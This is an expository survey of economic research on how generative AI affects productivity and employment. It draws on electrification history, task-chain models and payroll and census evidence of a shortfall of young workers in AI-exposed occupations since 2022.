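Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery. By 1929, electric motors supplied about 78 percent, according to Devine (1983). Productivity growth rose well after factories began using electric motors. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that for about three decades manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than its capital and labour inputs. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5 percent a year faster than those inputs.

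In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many firms first used electricity for "group drive", in which one motor turned a section of the same shafting to power a group of machines. This left the building and the order of work much as they were. The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed the shafts or walls strong enough to hold them, so firms could build on a single storey and place machines in the order in which materials moved through the plant. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. Firms delayed the switch to unit drive mainly because their old plants still worked and replacing them wasn't profitable. That changed when electricity became much cheaper after about 1914 and investment picked up in the 1920s.

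An economist who measured the effect of electric motors during the group-drive years would have missed most of their eventual effect. The trend in capital per unit of output also reversed. It rose in every major industry group between 1899 and 1909, but fell in fifteen of seventeen in the 1920s. The industries where capital became more productive also tended to have larger gains in output per worker. David and Wright point out that simple substitution between capital and labour would produce the opposite pattern.

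Electrification is an unreliable guide to timing, though, because the labour market changed at the same time. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent relative to other prices in about a decade. David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to the new factories and the new labour market together. With cheaper labour, electric motors might have taken longer to pay off.

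### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, expect AI to follow a similar course. Before a firm gains much from a general technology, it has to redesign its processes, train people and collect data. It pays for this work, but official statistics mostly don't count the results as investment. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms build up this hidden capital and too high once the capital starts to raise measured output, so the error forms a J shape when plotted over time.

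Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of services a year. In the second year, ten of them stop serving customers and redesign the firm's work around AI. In the third year, they return to their old jobs, and the new process adds $300,000 to the firm's output.

| Year | Output sold | Hidden investment | Measured output per worker | Output per worker including the investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
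| 1 | $10.0m | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $10.3m | $0 | $103,000 | $103,000 |

A study that compared the first two years would find that AI lowered productivity by 10 percent, while one that compared the last two would find a 14 percent increase. The lasting gain is 3 percent, and the firm had to give up $1 million of sales to get it.

For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the error from the stock of hidden capital (K), its yearly rental price (r), new hidden investment (I), its price (z) and measured output (Y):

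error in measured productivity growth = (rK / Y) × growth of K − (zI / Y) × growth of I

At first hidden investment grows much faster than the stock, so measured growth is too low. In a toy economy with assumed values, it is nearly 0.6 percentage points too low in each of the first two periods and about 0.3 points too high by the sixth.

The lag can be long even without new buildings. When firms installed large business-planning systems, they usually spent several times more on redesigning processes and training staff than on hardware and software. In an earlier study, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the productivity gains from firms' investments in computers peaked after about seven years. *AI Paradox* (Brault, Yang and Haghighi, 2026) cites a study in which American manufacturers that adopted AI lost productivity at first and gained later.

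Early employment data can mislead in the same way. Companies developing self-driving cars hire engineers years before any driver loses a job, so the data could show the technology creating work. The elasticity of substitution also tends to be higher in the long run, once firms can change things that were fixed at first. An estimate from a technology's first few years is therefore likely to understate how far firms will eventually replace people, even if it was correct for those years.

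### Why separate task effects don't add up

Most projections for AI estimate its effect on each task and add up the results. This works if changing one task doesn't affect the value of automating the others. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which it does, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. One badly done task can ruin the whole product, so output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. Imas thinks most real jobs are closer to this model than to a list of separate duties.

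Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. Suppose she spends eight hours a week on each of five tasks, the quality of each is proportional to the time she gives it, and her output is 1. If a machine takes over one task and matches her old quality, she has ten hours for each of the other four. Each becomes 25 percent better, and output rises to 1.25⁴, or 2.44. A second machine of the same kind raises it to 4.63. In most jobs, quality surely rises less than proportionally with time, which would shrink the gains.

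The first machine adds 1.44 to output and the second adds 2.19. If the price falls gradually, a firm will buy no machines until each costs about 1.8 units of output, then buy two at once. Someone who judged each task separately would have expected the firm to start buying later and the change to be smaller.

The worker in this job still works 40 hours, and what she does in them is worth more. Whether the firm then wants more or fewer people like her depends on how much more its customers will buy. A standard exposure measure would class 40 percent of her job as automated, and a forecaster might conclude from it that the firm needs 40 percent less of her time. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures that add up exposed tasks overstate displacement when tasks are linked like this. The worker's gain may not last. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a think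 tank, warns that her wage becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because her employer then has an alternative to her.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) links tasks by their order. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does only the analysis, she checks the analysis, but if AI finds the data, analyses them and drafts the report in one go, she checks only the report. Demirer and colleagues call such a sequence a chain. A longer chain needs no more checking, but it is more likely to fail somewhere.

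In this invented example, each of the three middle steps takes a person 60 minutes. Checking AI's work takes 40 minutes, whether it has done one step or all three, and a failed attempt has to be repeated and checked again.

| Chance that AI gets a step right | Expected time for one step with AI (60 minutes by hand) | Expected time for a three-step chain (180 minutes by hand) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 73 minutes | 240 minutes |
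| 65% | 62 minutes | 146 minutes |
| 80% | 50 minutes | 78 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 55 minutes |

At 65 percent, AI is slower than a person at every step, but the chain saves more than half an hour. Progress from 40 to 55 percent would have saved nothing, because the firm would still have done everything by hand. An economist who extrapolated from those years would have predicted no effect from further progress either.

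The position of the exposed steps matters too. Suppose AI has an 80 percent success rate on two of the three steps and can't do the third. AI saves 58 minutes if the two steps are next to each other but 20 if the human step falls between them, even though two-thirds of the work is exposed in both cases.

Demirer and colleagues compared published ratings of AI exposure with data on what people use the AI model Claude for. The steps people gave to AI tended to be adjacent, and people were more likely to use AI for a given kind of step in workflows where AI also did the neighbouring steps. Where exposed steps were scattered, people used AI for fewer of them. One weakness is that a language model supplied the order of tasks for most occupations, but the results also hold for business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. The data cover chatbot use, not how many people firms employ.

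Multiplying an average time saving by the number of exposed tasks can therefore overstate displacement when people spend the freed time on their remaining tasks, and understate it when AI becomes just reliable enough for firms to hand over a whole sequence of tasks. The theory also doesn't predict what jobs will look like afterwards. In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI can make jobs broader, because each one requires less skill, or narrower, because passing work between people gets easier.

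### What executives report

A large international survey suggests that few firms have reorganized much around AI. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Over the next three, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. They therefore expected extra sales to account for a little over half of the productivity gain. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

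The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) describes a survey of American financial executives, conducted mostly in late 2025, that also found little sign of job losses from AI. Larger companies did expect to shift from routine clerical jobs towards skilled technical ones. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who analysed 734 responses, call adoption widespread but shallow, because most firms mainly buy subscriptions. The median firm in the survey expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, but the mean was $8.3 million, so a few large companies may be reorganizing substantially while most firms only provide chatbots to their staff.

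Asking executives is useful because they can report the changes they attribute to AI, as the survey team note in a column for the Japanese research institute RIETI. Employment figures mix those changes with everything else that happened to the firm. But to answer, an executive has to imagine the same firm without AI, and may misjudge the difference. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

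### Observed changes in jobs

There is less evidence on which tasks make up a job. David Autor compared the tasks in American occupations in 1977 and 2018, and Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* reports that 64.5 percent of the tasks that disappeared were routine, while 75.6 percent of those that appeared were abstract. Some occupations lost their supporting tasks and became more specialized and better paid. Others lost the task that had set them apart, and their pay fell. An occupation could therefore keep its name but become quite a different job, which limits how useful a coefficient for that occupation is in forecasting.

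Autor wrote in lecture slides from March 2026 that "we know almost nothing about this so far", referring to how organizations change when they adopt AI. Brault and colleagues cite a Danish survey in which 8 percent of employees had taken on new tasks after language models arrived. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They used online résumés and job advertisements to follow about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms.

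Hosseini and Lichtinger counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7 percent of firms in the data but about 16 percent of employment. Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed similar trends until the end of 2022. Within six quarters, it then fell by about 9 percent at adopters relative to other firms, while the trend for senior staff hardly changed. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm gives a similar result, which rules out any shock that hit all of a firm's staff equally.

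They also found that after 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior staff, but not in those for senior staff. Juniors didn't noticeably take over senior tasks in return, although AI had helped beginners most in several experiments. This is evidence that firms have reorganized work, at least in what they ask of new recruits.

Statements about layoffs are a poor substitute for such data. In an April 2024 survey that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, 78 percent of 804 American hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. But at the adopting firms, juniors became less likely to leave or lose their jobs than juniors elsewhere, and their numbers fell because the firms hired fewer of them.

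Firms chose whether to adopt AI, so something else might explain the difference, most obviously higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic technology boom. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that juniors at adopters were more sensitive to interest rates, and the fall remains when they compare firms in the same industry. That makes these explanations less likely, but doesn't exclude others, such as differences in remote work. The comparison also doesn't measure the change in total junior employment, which economists call the missing intercept problem. If adopters employ 16 percent of juniors and nothing changes elsewhere, a 9 percent fall amounts to 1.4 percent of all junior jobs. But other firms may have hired some of the people adopters didn't, or cut back as well.

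### Hiring for a future that hasn't arrived

The fall in junior employment began in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. That is fast for automation, since firms took much longer to reorganize around electricity and computers. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms held back hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon.

The reasoning is easy to illustrate. Suppose a firm spends $30,000 on recruiting and training a junior, who then earns it $15,000 a year more than her pay for three years. Hiring her is worthwhile. But if managers think there is some chance, q, that AI will take over her work after the first year, the expected return is:

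$15,000 + (1 − q) × $30,000

Once q passes one-half, this is less than the cost of hiring her. A firm could stop hiring juniors because its managers' estimate of q moved from 45 to 55 percent, with no change in what AI did at the firm. It would have no reason to dismiss the juniors it had already trained, because it has already paid for their training. This matches the data, in which hiring fell but departures did not rise.

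Other evidence also supports this explanation. Companies mentioned AI more often in calls with investors from late 2022, and some prominent ones announced in early 2023 that they were changing their hiring because of it. But Hosseini and Lichtinger say their data can't test the explanation directly, and one of their results fits it less well. When they lined firms up by the date of their first advertisement for an AI specialist, junior employment showed no significant fall in the two years before that date and began to fall about two quarters after it. If firms had been acting purely on expectations, the fall could have begun earlier. But advertising for such a specialist is itself a sign that managers expect a lot from AI.

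The surveys suggest that this effect can't be very large at the typical firm. An executive who expects AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over three years has little reason to stop recruiting. Expectations could matter much more at the firms most convinced that AI will reduce employment, and for their most junior jobs.

The evidence is thinner for students. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* notes that AI has become common in medical imaging, but radiologists are now in short supply. An American who started medical school in 2016 would have finished training as a radiologist around 2025, so if many students had taken the advice, the shortage would be worse today, and a later study might have blamed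 AI for the missing radiologists. Enrolment in AI courses at leading universities roughly tripled in the decade before 2017, which suggests that students do move towards promising fields. But they could have been responding to rising pay rather than making long-range forecasts.

### How expectations distort before-and-after comparisons

Suppose adopting AI would by itself reduce a firm's junior staff from 100 to 90. The effect an economist measures depends on when the firm acts and which AI it is preparing for.

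| What the firm does | Juniors at adoption | Juniors two years later | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only once the AI is in use | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Starts cutting its hiring before adoption | 95 | 90 | −5% |
| Also cuts hiring because of AI it expects later | 100 | 80 | −20% |

In the second case, the firm made half of the adjustment before the study began, so the estimate is too small. In the third case, the estimate is too large for the technology in use. If the better AI fails to arrive, the firm will have to hire again, and Hosseini and Lichtinger accept that the decline they found may be temporary for this reason. An economist who used the 20 percent to forecast the effect of the next generation of AI would count part of that effect twice.

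The problem remains even with a comparison group. If firms without AI also cut junior hiring by 4 percent because they expect to adopt it, the estimate in the first case shrinks from −10 to −6 percent. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters showed no earlier decline, which is evidence against the second case but doesn't rule out anticipation that adopters shared with other firms.

Students' choices can also distort the result. If fewer people train for an exposed occupation, its junior employment falls even if employers want as many recruits as before, and the shortage keeps wages up. A study would then overstate how many jobs AI eliminated and understate its downward pressure on pay. Job advertisements help to distinguish a fall in applicants from a fall in employers' demand. Firms that adopted AI posted fewer junior vacancies, which a shortage of applicants is unlikely to explain.

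### Does slow reorganization buy time?

One defence of the historical estimates is that firms reorganize slowly. Electricity took about forty years to transform American manufacturing. Investment in information technology took around a decade to show up in industry productivity statistics, and online shopping grew from 0.2 percent of American retail sales in 1999 to nearly 10 percent two decades later. If AI spreads at a similar pace, most firms will work much as they do now for the rest of the 2020s, and estimates based on that way of working should remain usable.

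Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to research described by Chicago Booth Review. Brault and colleagues also expect it to have broader effects sooner than earlier technologies, because firms can get it over the internet at almost no cost. But firms can adopt a technology without reorganizing around it, as some did when they attached an electric motor to their old shafting. Recent figures show the same gap. 69 percent of firms use AI, while 3.7 percent had advertised for someone to build it into their work, although the figures come from different samples and the second is older. So far, the speed of adoption does little to refute the reply.

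A better reason to doubt it is that firms adopting AI mostly don't face the main cause of the delay in electrification, which was that factory owners waited for serviceable buildings and machines to wear out. Baslandze and colleagues found that, unlike in earlier waves of technology, the typical firm adopting AI has added little capital. It has no plant to scrap, so it only has to change processes and retrain people, which is still slow. The seven-year lag for computers is probably a better guide to how long that takes than the forty years for electricity. If so, firms that started in 2023 would see their largest gains around 2030.

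Firms can change their hiring before they reorganize around AI. Junior employment fell within a few quarters at firms that had barely begun to change how they worked. Old estimates of how quickly firms reorganize may therefore remain usable for several more years, while old estimates of entry-level hiring already fail.

Even the slower relations might not fade gradually. If firms switch to long chains of AI work only once each step is reliable enough, several years of little change could come just before a large one. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the later stages of automation to be slow. In its model, data from automated tasks help to automate others, but the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks ever more slowly. If the share halved each time the number of years doubled, for example, it would fall from 40 percent in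 year 10 to 20 percent in year 20, but would take until year 40 to reach 10 percent. Automation need not be slow in the model's early years, when its pace depends on how useful the data from one task are for automating the next.

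## Employment data since 2022

Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at the small share of firms that had advertised for AI specialists. Payroll records and government statistics cover far more of the labour market and now extend more than three years past the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They show a large shortfall of young workers in occupations exposed to AI and little change for anyone else. Economists disagree about how much of the shortfall AI caused, partly because recessions have produced similar shortfalls.

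### Young workers on American payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and tracked employment in each group by age.

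Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The November 2025 version of the study reported a 16 percent decline on a different measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm in the same month, so that a general hiring freeze at a firm with many exposed young workers would not count as an effect of exposure. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next eleven months. After the team improved how they matched job titles to occupations, the within-firm estimate still pointed to a decline but depended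 more on which firms they included.

Total employment shows no such gap. It grew by about 6 percent in the sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. In July 2026, employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with 1.1 percent in the least exposed, according to Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update of the same data. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large shortfall among them has little effect on the total.

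The next table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, in percentage points. These estimates use firms that ADP has tracked since 2018. The last column adjusts for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
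| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the figures for the youngest group are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the adjusted one only at the 10 percent level.

Firms cut back mainly by hiring fewer young people. Departures don't explain the gap, because young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and other occupations, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

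Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Claude to separate uses in which AI does a task from uses in which it helps someone do it. A one-standard-deviation increase in automating use was associated with about 10 points less employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the association faded with age. Assistive use showed no such decline. Task models predict this pattern when automation and assistance have different effects, and it is harder to explain by a general slump in hiring.

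### Education and the size of the gap

Adjusting for education halves the gap for the youngest workers. In the sample of firms tracked since 2021, the adjustment shrinks the gap from 19.3 to 5.9 points, and the remaining gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, while graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so the effects of exposure and education are hard to separate.

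The better estimate depends on why graduates are struggling. If the pandemic damaged their schooling, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason unrelated to AI, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI may hurt young graduates because it can reproduce much of what they learned from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates doesn't settle the question. Where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, which education alone can't explain. Where more than 70 percent have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and exposure made less difference.

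Exposed occupations also followed a different trend before ChatGPT. Their young workforce grew about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since lost about 30. By November 2022 the fall had roughly cancelled the pandemic gain. A return to normal would have ended there, but their relative employment kept falling for more than three years. This is a reasonable argument that the decline was more than a return to normal, though it assumes that 2018–2019 was normal. The November 2025 version reported that exposure did not meaningfully predict young people's employment in earlier years, whereas the revision reports that the trends had already diverged.

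National data show a much smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP payroll sample, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where the payroll data show a gap of 7 points but the survey shows exposed occupations growing 25 points faster. Changes to the survey's population weights explain some of this difference. The finding is fairly solid for young people in office industries, but forecasters shouldn't apply the 19 percent figure to the whole country.

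### Government hiring records and Danish workplaces

Lee Tucker, an economist at the US Census Bureau, found a similar decline in records that cover most private employers. These records do not give occupations, so *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compares industries within states. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring, and the pattern appears in most sectors.

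The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but mainly because fewer young people were left in these industries, so the recovery does not show that the problem was over. If an employer used to hire 20 young people a year into a group of 100 and now hires 17 into a group of 85, its hiring rate is the same but it has 15 percent fewer young staff.

Neither study has data on which employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard collected such data for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation. The survey covered eleven exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists and office clerks. They then compared how workers who used chatbots and those who did not had fared since ChatGPT's release.

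The study found no effect of chatbot use on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Most users (85 percent) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or clerical work, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. So far, workers have usually found other tasks to do within their jobs, and some have used AI to move into better-paid jobs. Both findings fit the older pattern in which workers adapt by moving to other tasks.

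Early-career employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, and that hiring and departures did not differ either. In their data, 43 percent of workers were at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, so the comparison does not depend on a few enthusiastic adopters.

The Danish result seems to contradict the American evidence that junior employment fell at adopting firms. But the definitions of adoption differ, and encouraging staff to use a chatbot takes much less commitment than advertising for a specialist to build AI into the business. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents were widely used. And if adopters and other employers both hired less because they expected AI to improve, comparing them would not show that effect. The Danish result is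 mainly evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms hire fewer juniors because the chatbots they already use do the juniors' work.

### Interest rates, remote work and a slow job market

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, which he takes as a sign that something other than ChatGPT caused the decline.

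Interest rates explain little of the gap in the payroll data. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity only reduces the gap for the youngest workers from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity is based on the effects of monetary policy before 2020, mostly on goods-producing industries, and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. The check relies on an old reduced-form estimate, so it has the weakness that Lucas identified. Using another method, Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment, or about 3 of the 12 points, but not for the sudden fall in hiring.

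Remote work is another possible explanation, because it can make inexperienced staff harder to train and supervise. Adjusting for it reduces the payroll gap from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounted for much more of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a decline, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in the data.

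American employers have also been hiring fewer people of all ages while keeping the staff they have. This hurts newcomers most, because people who already have jobs don't need a new offer to stay employed. According to Higher Ed Dive, the economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens emphasize this explanation but attribute roughly a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. A shortage of jobs for people without those skills is a different problem from machines taking over entry-level work, and would need a different remedy.

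### The same gap in two recessions

If a hiring slump can produce this pattern on its own, it should have appeared in earlier recessions. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for it in the same government records that Tucker used. They sorted industries by today's AI exposure and calculated how employment changed around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when generative AI did not exist. Their measure subtracts twice:

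relative change = (young, exposed − young, other) − (older, exposed − older, other)

The table gives their results for workers aged 22 to 24 and 35 to 44 in 21 states. Changes are in log points, which are close to percentages when the changes are small. The recent period runs from 2021–2022 to the end of 2025.

| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
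| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Relative change | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The relative change is nearly the same in all three periods. A large gap between young and older workers in exposed industries does not prove that AI is the cause, because these industries also cut back on young workers in earlier recessions.

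The recent gap of 17.8 points is unusual because it occurred while the economy was growing. Meng and Chen calculated the same measure for 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the recession itself. Nearly all the results lay between −8.4 and +8.3, and none was as large as the recent gap. But exposed industries cluster in a few sectors, and when Meng and Chen reassigned the exposure labels at random within broad sectors, they got a gap at least this large about 12 percent of the time. The cause could therefore still be something that hit whole sectors, such as the end of the technology boom.

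Older workers' employment in exposed industries fell in both recessions and has grown slightly since 2022, but most of that difference reflects the general state of the economy. In the recessions, older workers in exposed industries did about as well as older workers elsewhere. Since 2022, they have done nearly 5 points worse, a gap roughly twice the standard error. Older workers may be less protected from whatever is affecting those industries than their stable employment suggests.

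The evidence on hiring also depends on what counts as a hire. If someone starts in January and leaves in February, the records can include both a hire and a departure, or neither if they cover only people still employed at the end of the quarter. Departures contribute 19 points to the relative decline and hires 5 when every start and exit is included, compared with 9 and 15 when short stints are left out. Tucker's finding concerns hires who stayed until the end of the quarter.

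Meng and Chen also checked the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It showed a relative decline of only 1.8 points up to June 2025, but 12.7 points from July 2025 to September 2026. In the later period, the number of young people in exposed occupations was about the same as in 2022, while the number of young people in other occupations and of older workers in exposed occupations had each grown by about 8 percent. The decline may have started earlier than the survey suggests, because before mid-2025 the sample was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 11 points. When every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally, the decline shrinks to 2 points and could easily be due to chance.

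The decline begins in mid-2022 according to Deming, at ChatGPT's release in Tucker's data, and in mid-2025 in the household survey. Economists need a more definite date to attribute it to AI.

### A different age pattern

In the patent record, workers over 45 lost the most when new technology reached their occupation. Since 2022, the losses have been among people under 26. But the two findings rest on different comparisons. Schmidt and colleagues followed the same generation for a decade or more, whereas the payroll study looks at whoever is aged 22 to 25 in a given month. Almost everyone in that group in June 2026 was too young to belong to it when ChatGPT was released. The payroll figures therefore measure how many newcomers enter exposed occupations, while the census figures measure what happened to people who were already working. Comparable ten-year results on AI for workers who were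 over 45 in 2022 won't exist until about 2032.

Older workers could still lose heavily later, since the effects of past technologies built up over decades and firms may have cut hiring first. The historical pattern had exceptions before AI, such as the German factories where robots mainly hurt young people. Who loses seems to depend on how employers adjust as well as on which tasks the machine performs.

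The case for a break is that a recession-sized gap has opened without a recession, has continued to widen, and is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks. No rival explanation predicts all of this by itself, although several together might. The usual tests can't yet show whether there was a break, because they need more years of data after the suspected date. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That is true of claims about how much harm AI has caused, but the shortfall of young workers in office industries now appears in several sources, and forecasters have to allow for it whatever its cause.

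### How much displacement the null results exclude

Most studies that compare AI-exposed and unexposed occupations across all ages find no clear difference in employment growth. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, published one such comparison in May 2026. People often take these null results as evidence that AI isn't displacing workers, or that it is affecting employment as slowly as earlier technologies did, but the strength of that evidence depends on how small an effect the studies could have detected.

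Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, used surveys of how people spend their working time to estimate how many jobs generative AI could displace. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their work hours and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of those hours. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, they would eliminate roughly 2.2 to 3.5 million of nearly 160 million payroll jobs. That loss would be serious, but it would be hard to see in the national total if it were spread over several years.

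Meng and Chen describe the response of employment with one number, q:

change in log employment = −q × share of work time done with AI

Suppose people in an occupation do 10 percent of their work with AI and save 3.6 percent of their time. If employers cut staff by the full amount saved, employment falls by about 3.6 percent and q is 0.36. If they cut no staff, q is zero. The surveys imply that q would be about 0.36 under full displacement over the dates relevant to the Budget Lab's comparison.

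Meng and Chen repeated that comparison with data from the Current Population Survey. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment grew by 1.3 log points more in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones, with a 95 percent interval from −5.0 to +7.6. This interval allows values of the response measure q up to 0.39, just above the 0.36 that full displacement implies.

The conversion implies that people in the more exposed occupations do about 13 percentage points more of their work with AI. Full displacement should therefore have lowered relative employment by about 4.6 percent (0.36 × 13), which is just inside the interval. The interval also includes zero and the forecast that Schmidt and colleagues built from past automation, a relative decline of 0.65 percent a year, or about 2 percent between ChatGPT's release and early 2026. The data therefore can't distinguish among these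 three possibilities, though the forecast is only roughly comparable because it contrasts educated with less educated work.

They are also compatible with the payroll study. If young people make up a tenth of the workforce in exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall among them lowers total employment in those occupations by about 2 percent, which a comparison covering all ages could easily miss.

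A similar comparison based on work by Bharat Chandar gives an upper limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35. Removing the trend from 2015 to 2019 lowers the Budget Lab limit only to 0.38. An earlier calculation put that adjusted limit below the benchmark, which would have ruled out full displacement, but the conclusion changed when Meng and Chen ran far more simulations. These differences are too small to justify confidence in either direction.

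The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- People's use of AI rises in proportion to the measured exposure of their occupation.
- Employers in every occupation respond in the same way to each hour of AI use.
- The surveys of working time describe the same population as the employment data.
- Nothing else that affects employment is related to exposure.
- Displaced workers don't move into the less exposed occupations, which would make the gap look larger than the displacement.

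The first assumption, that AI use rises in proportion to exposure, is especially doubtful. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, hours of AI use rise only about a quarter as steeply as this assumption implies, although the estimate is imprecise and may not hold for individual occupations. If it did hold, the exposed and unexposed groups would differ much less in their use of AI. Full displacement would then lower relative employment by only about 1 percent, and the null result would rule out even less. The interval would exclude full displacement only if hours of AI use rose at least 10 percent more steeply than the assumption implies.

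The reported time savings may also be wrong, as they were for the programmers in METR's first trial. Even accurate figures would not set an upper limit on job losses, because a firm that expects better AI may cut its hiring by more than the labour current systems save.

Official employment figures for 686 occupations show much the same pattern. Meng and Chen compared occupations within broad groups and found no clear relation between AI use and employment growth from 2022 to 2025. When all occupations were compared together, those with AI use one standard deviation higher grew 2.7 log points less, but they had also grown 1.6 log points less between 2016 and 2019, before generative AI was in use. Unemployment rates are an even weaker test, because Meng and Chen estimate that about 45 percent of unemployed people leave unemployment each month, either by finding a job or by giving up the search,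 so even substantial displacement would raise the rate only slightly.

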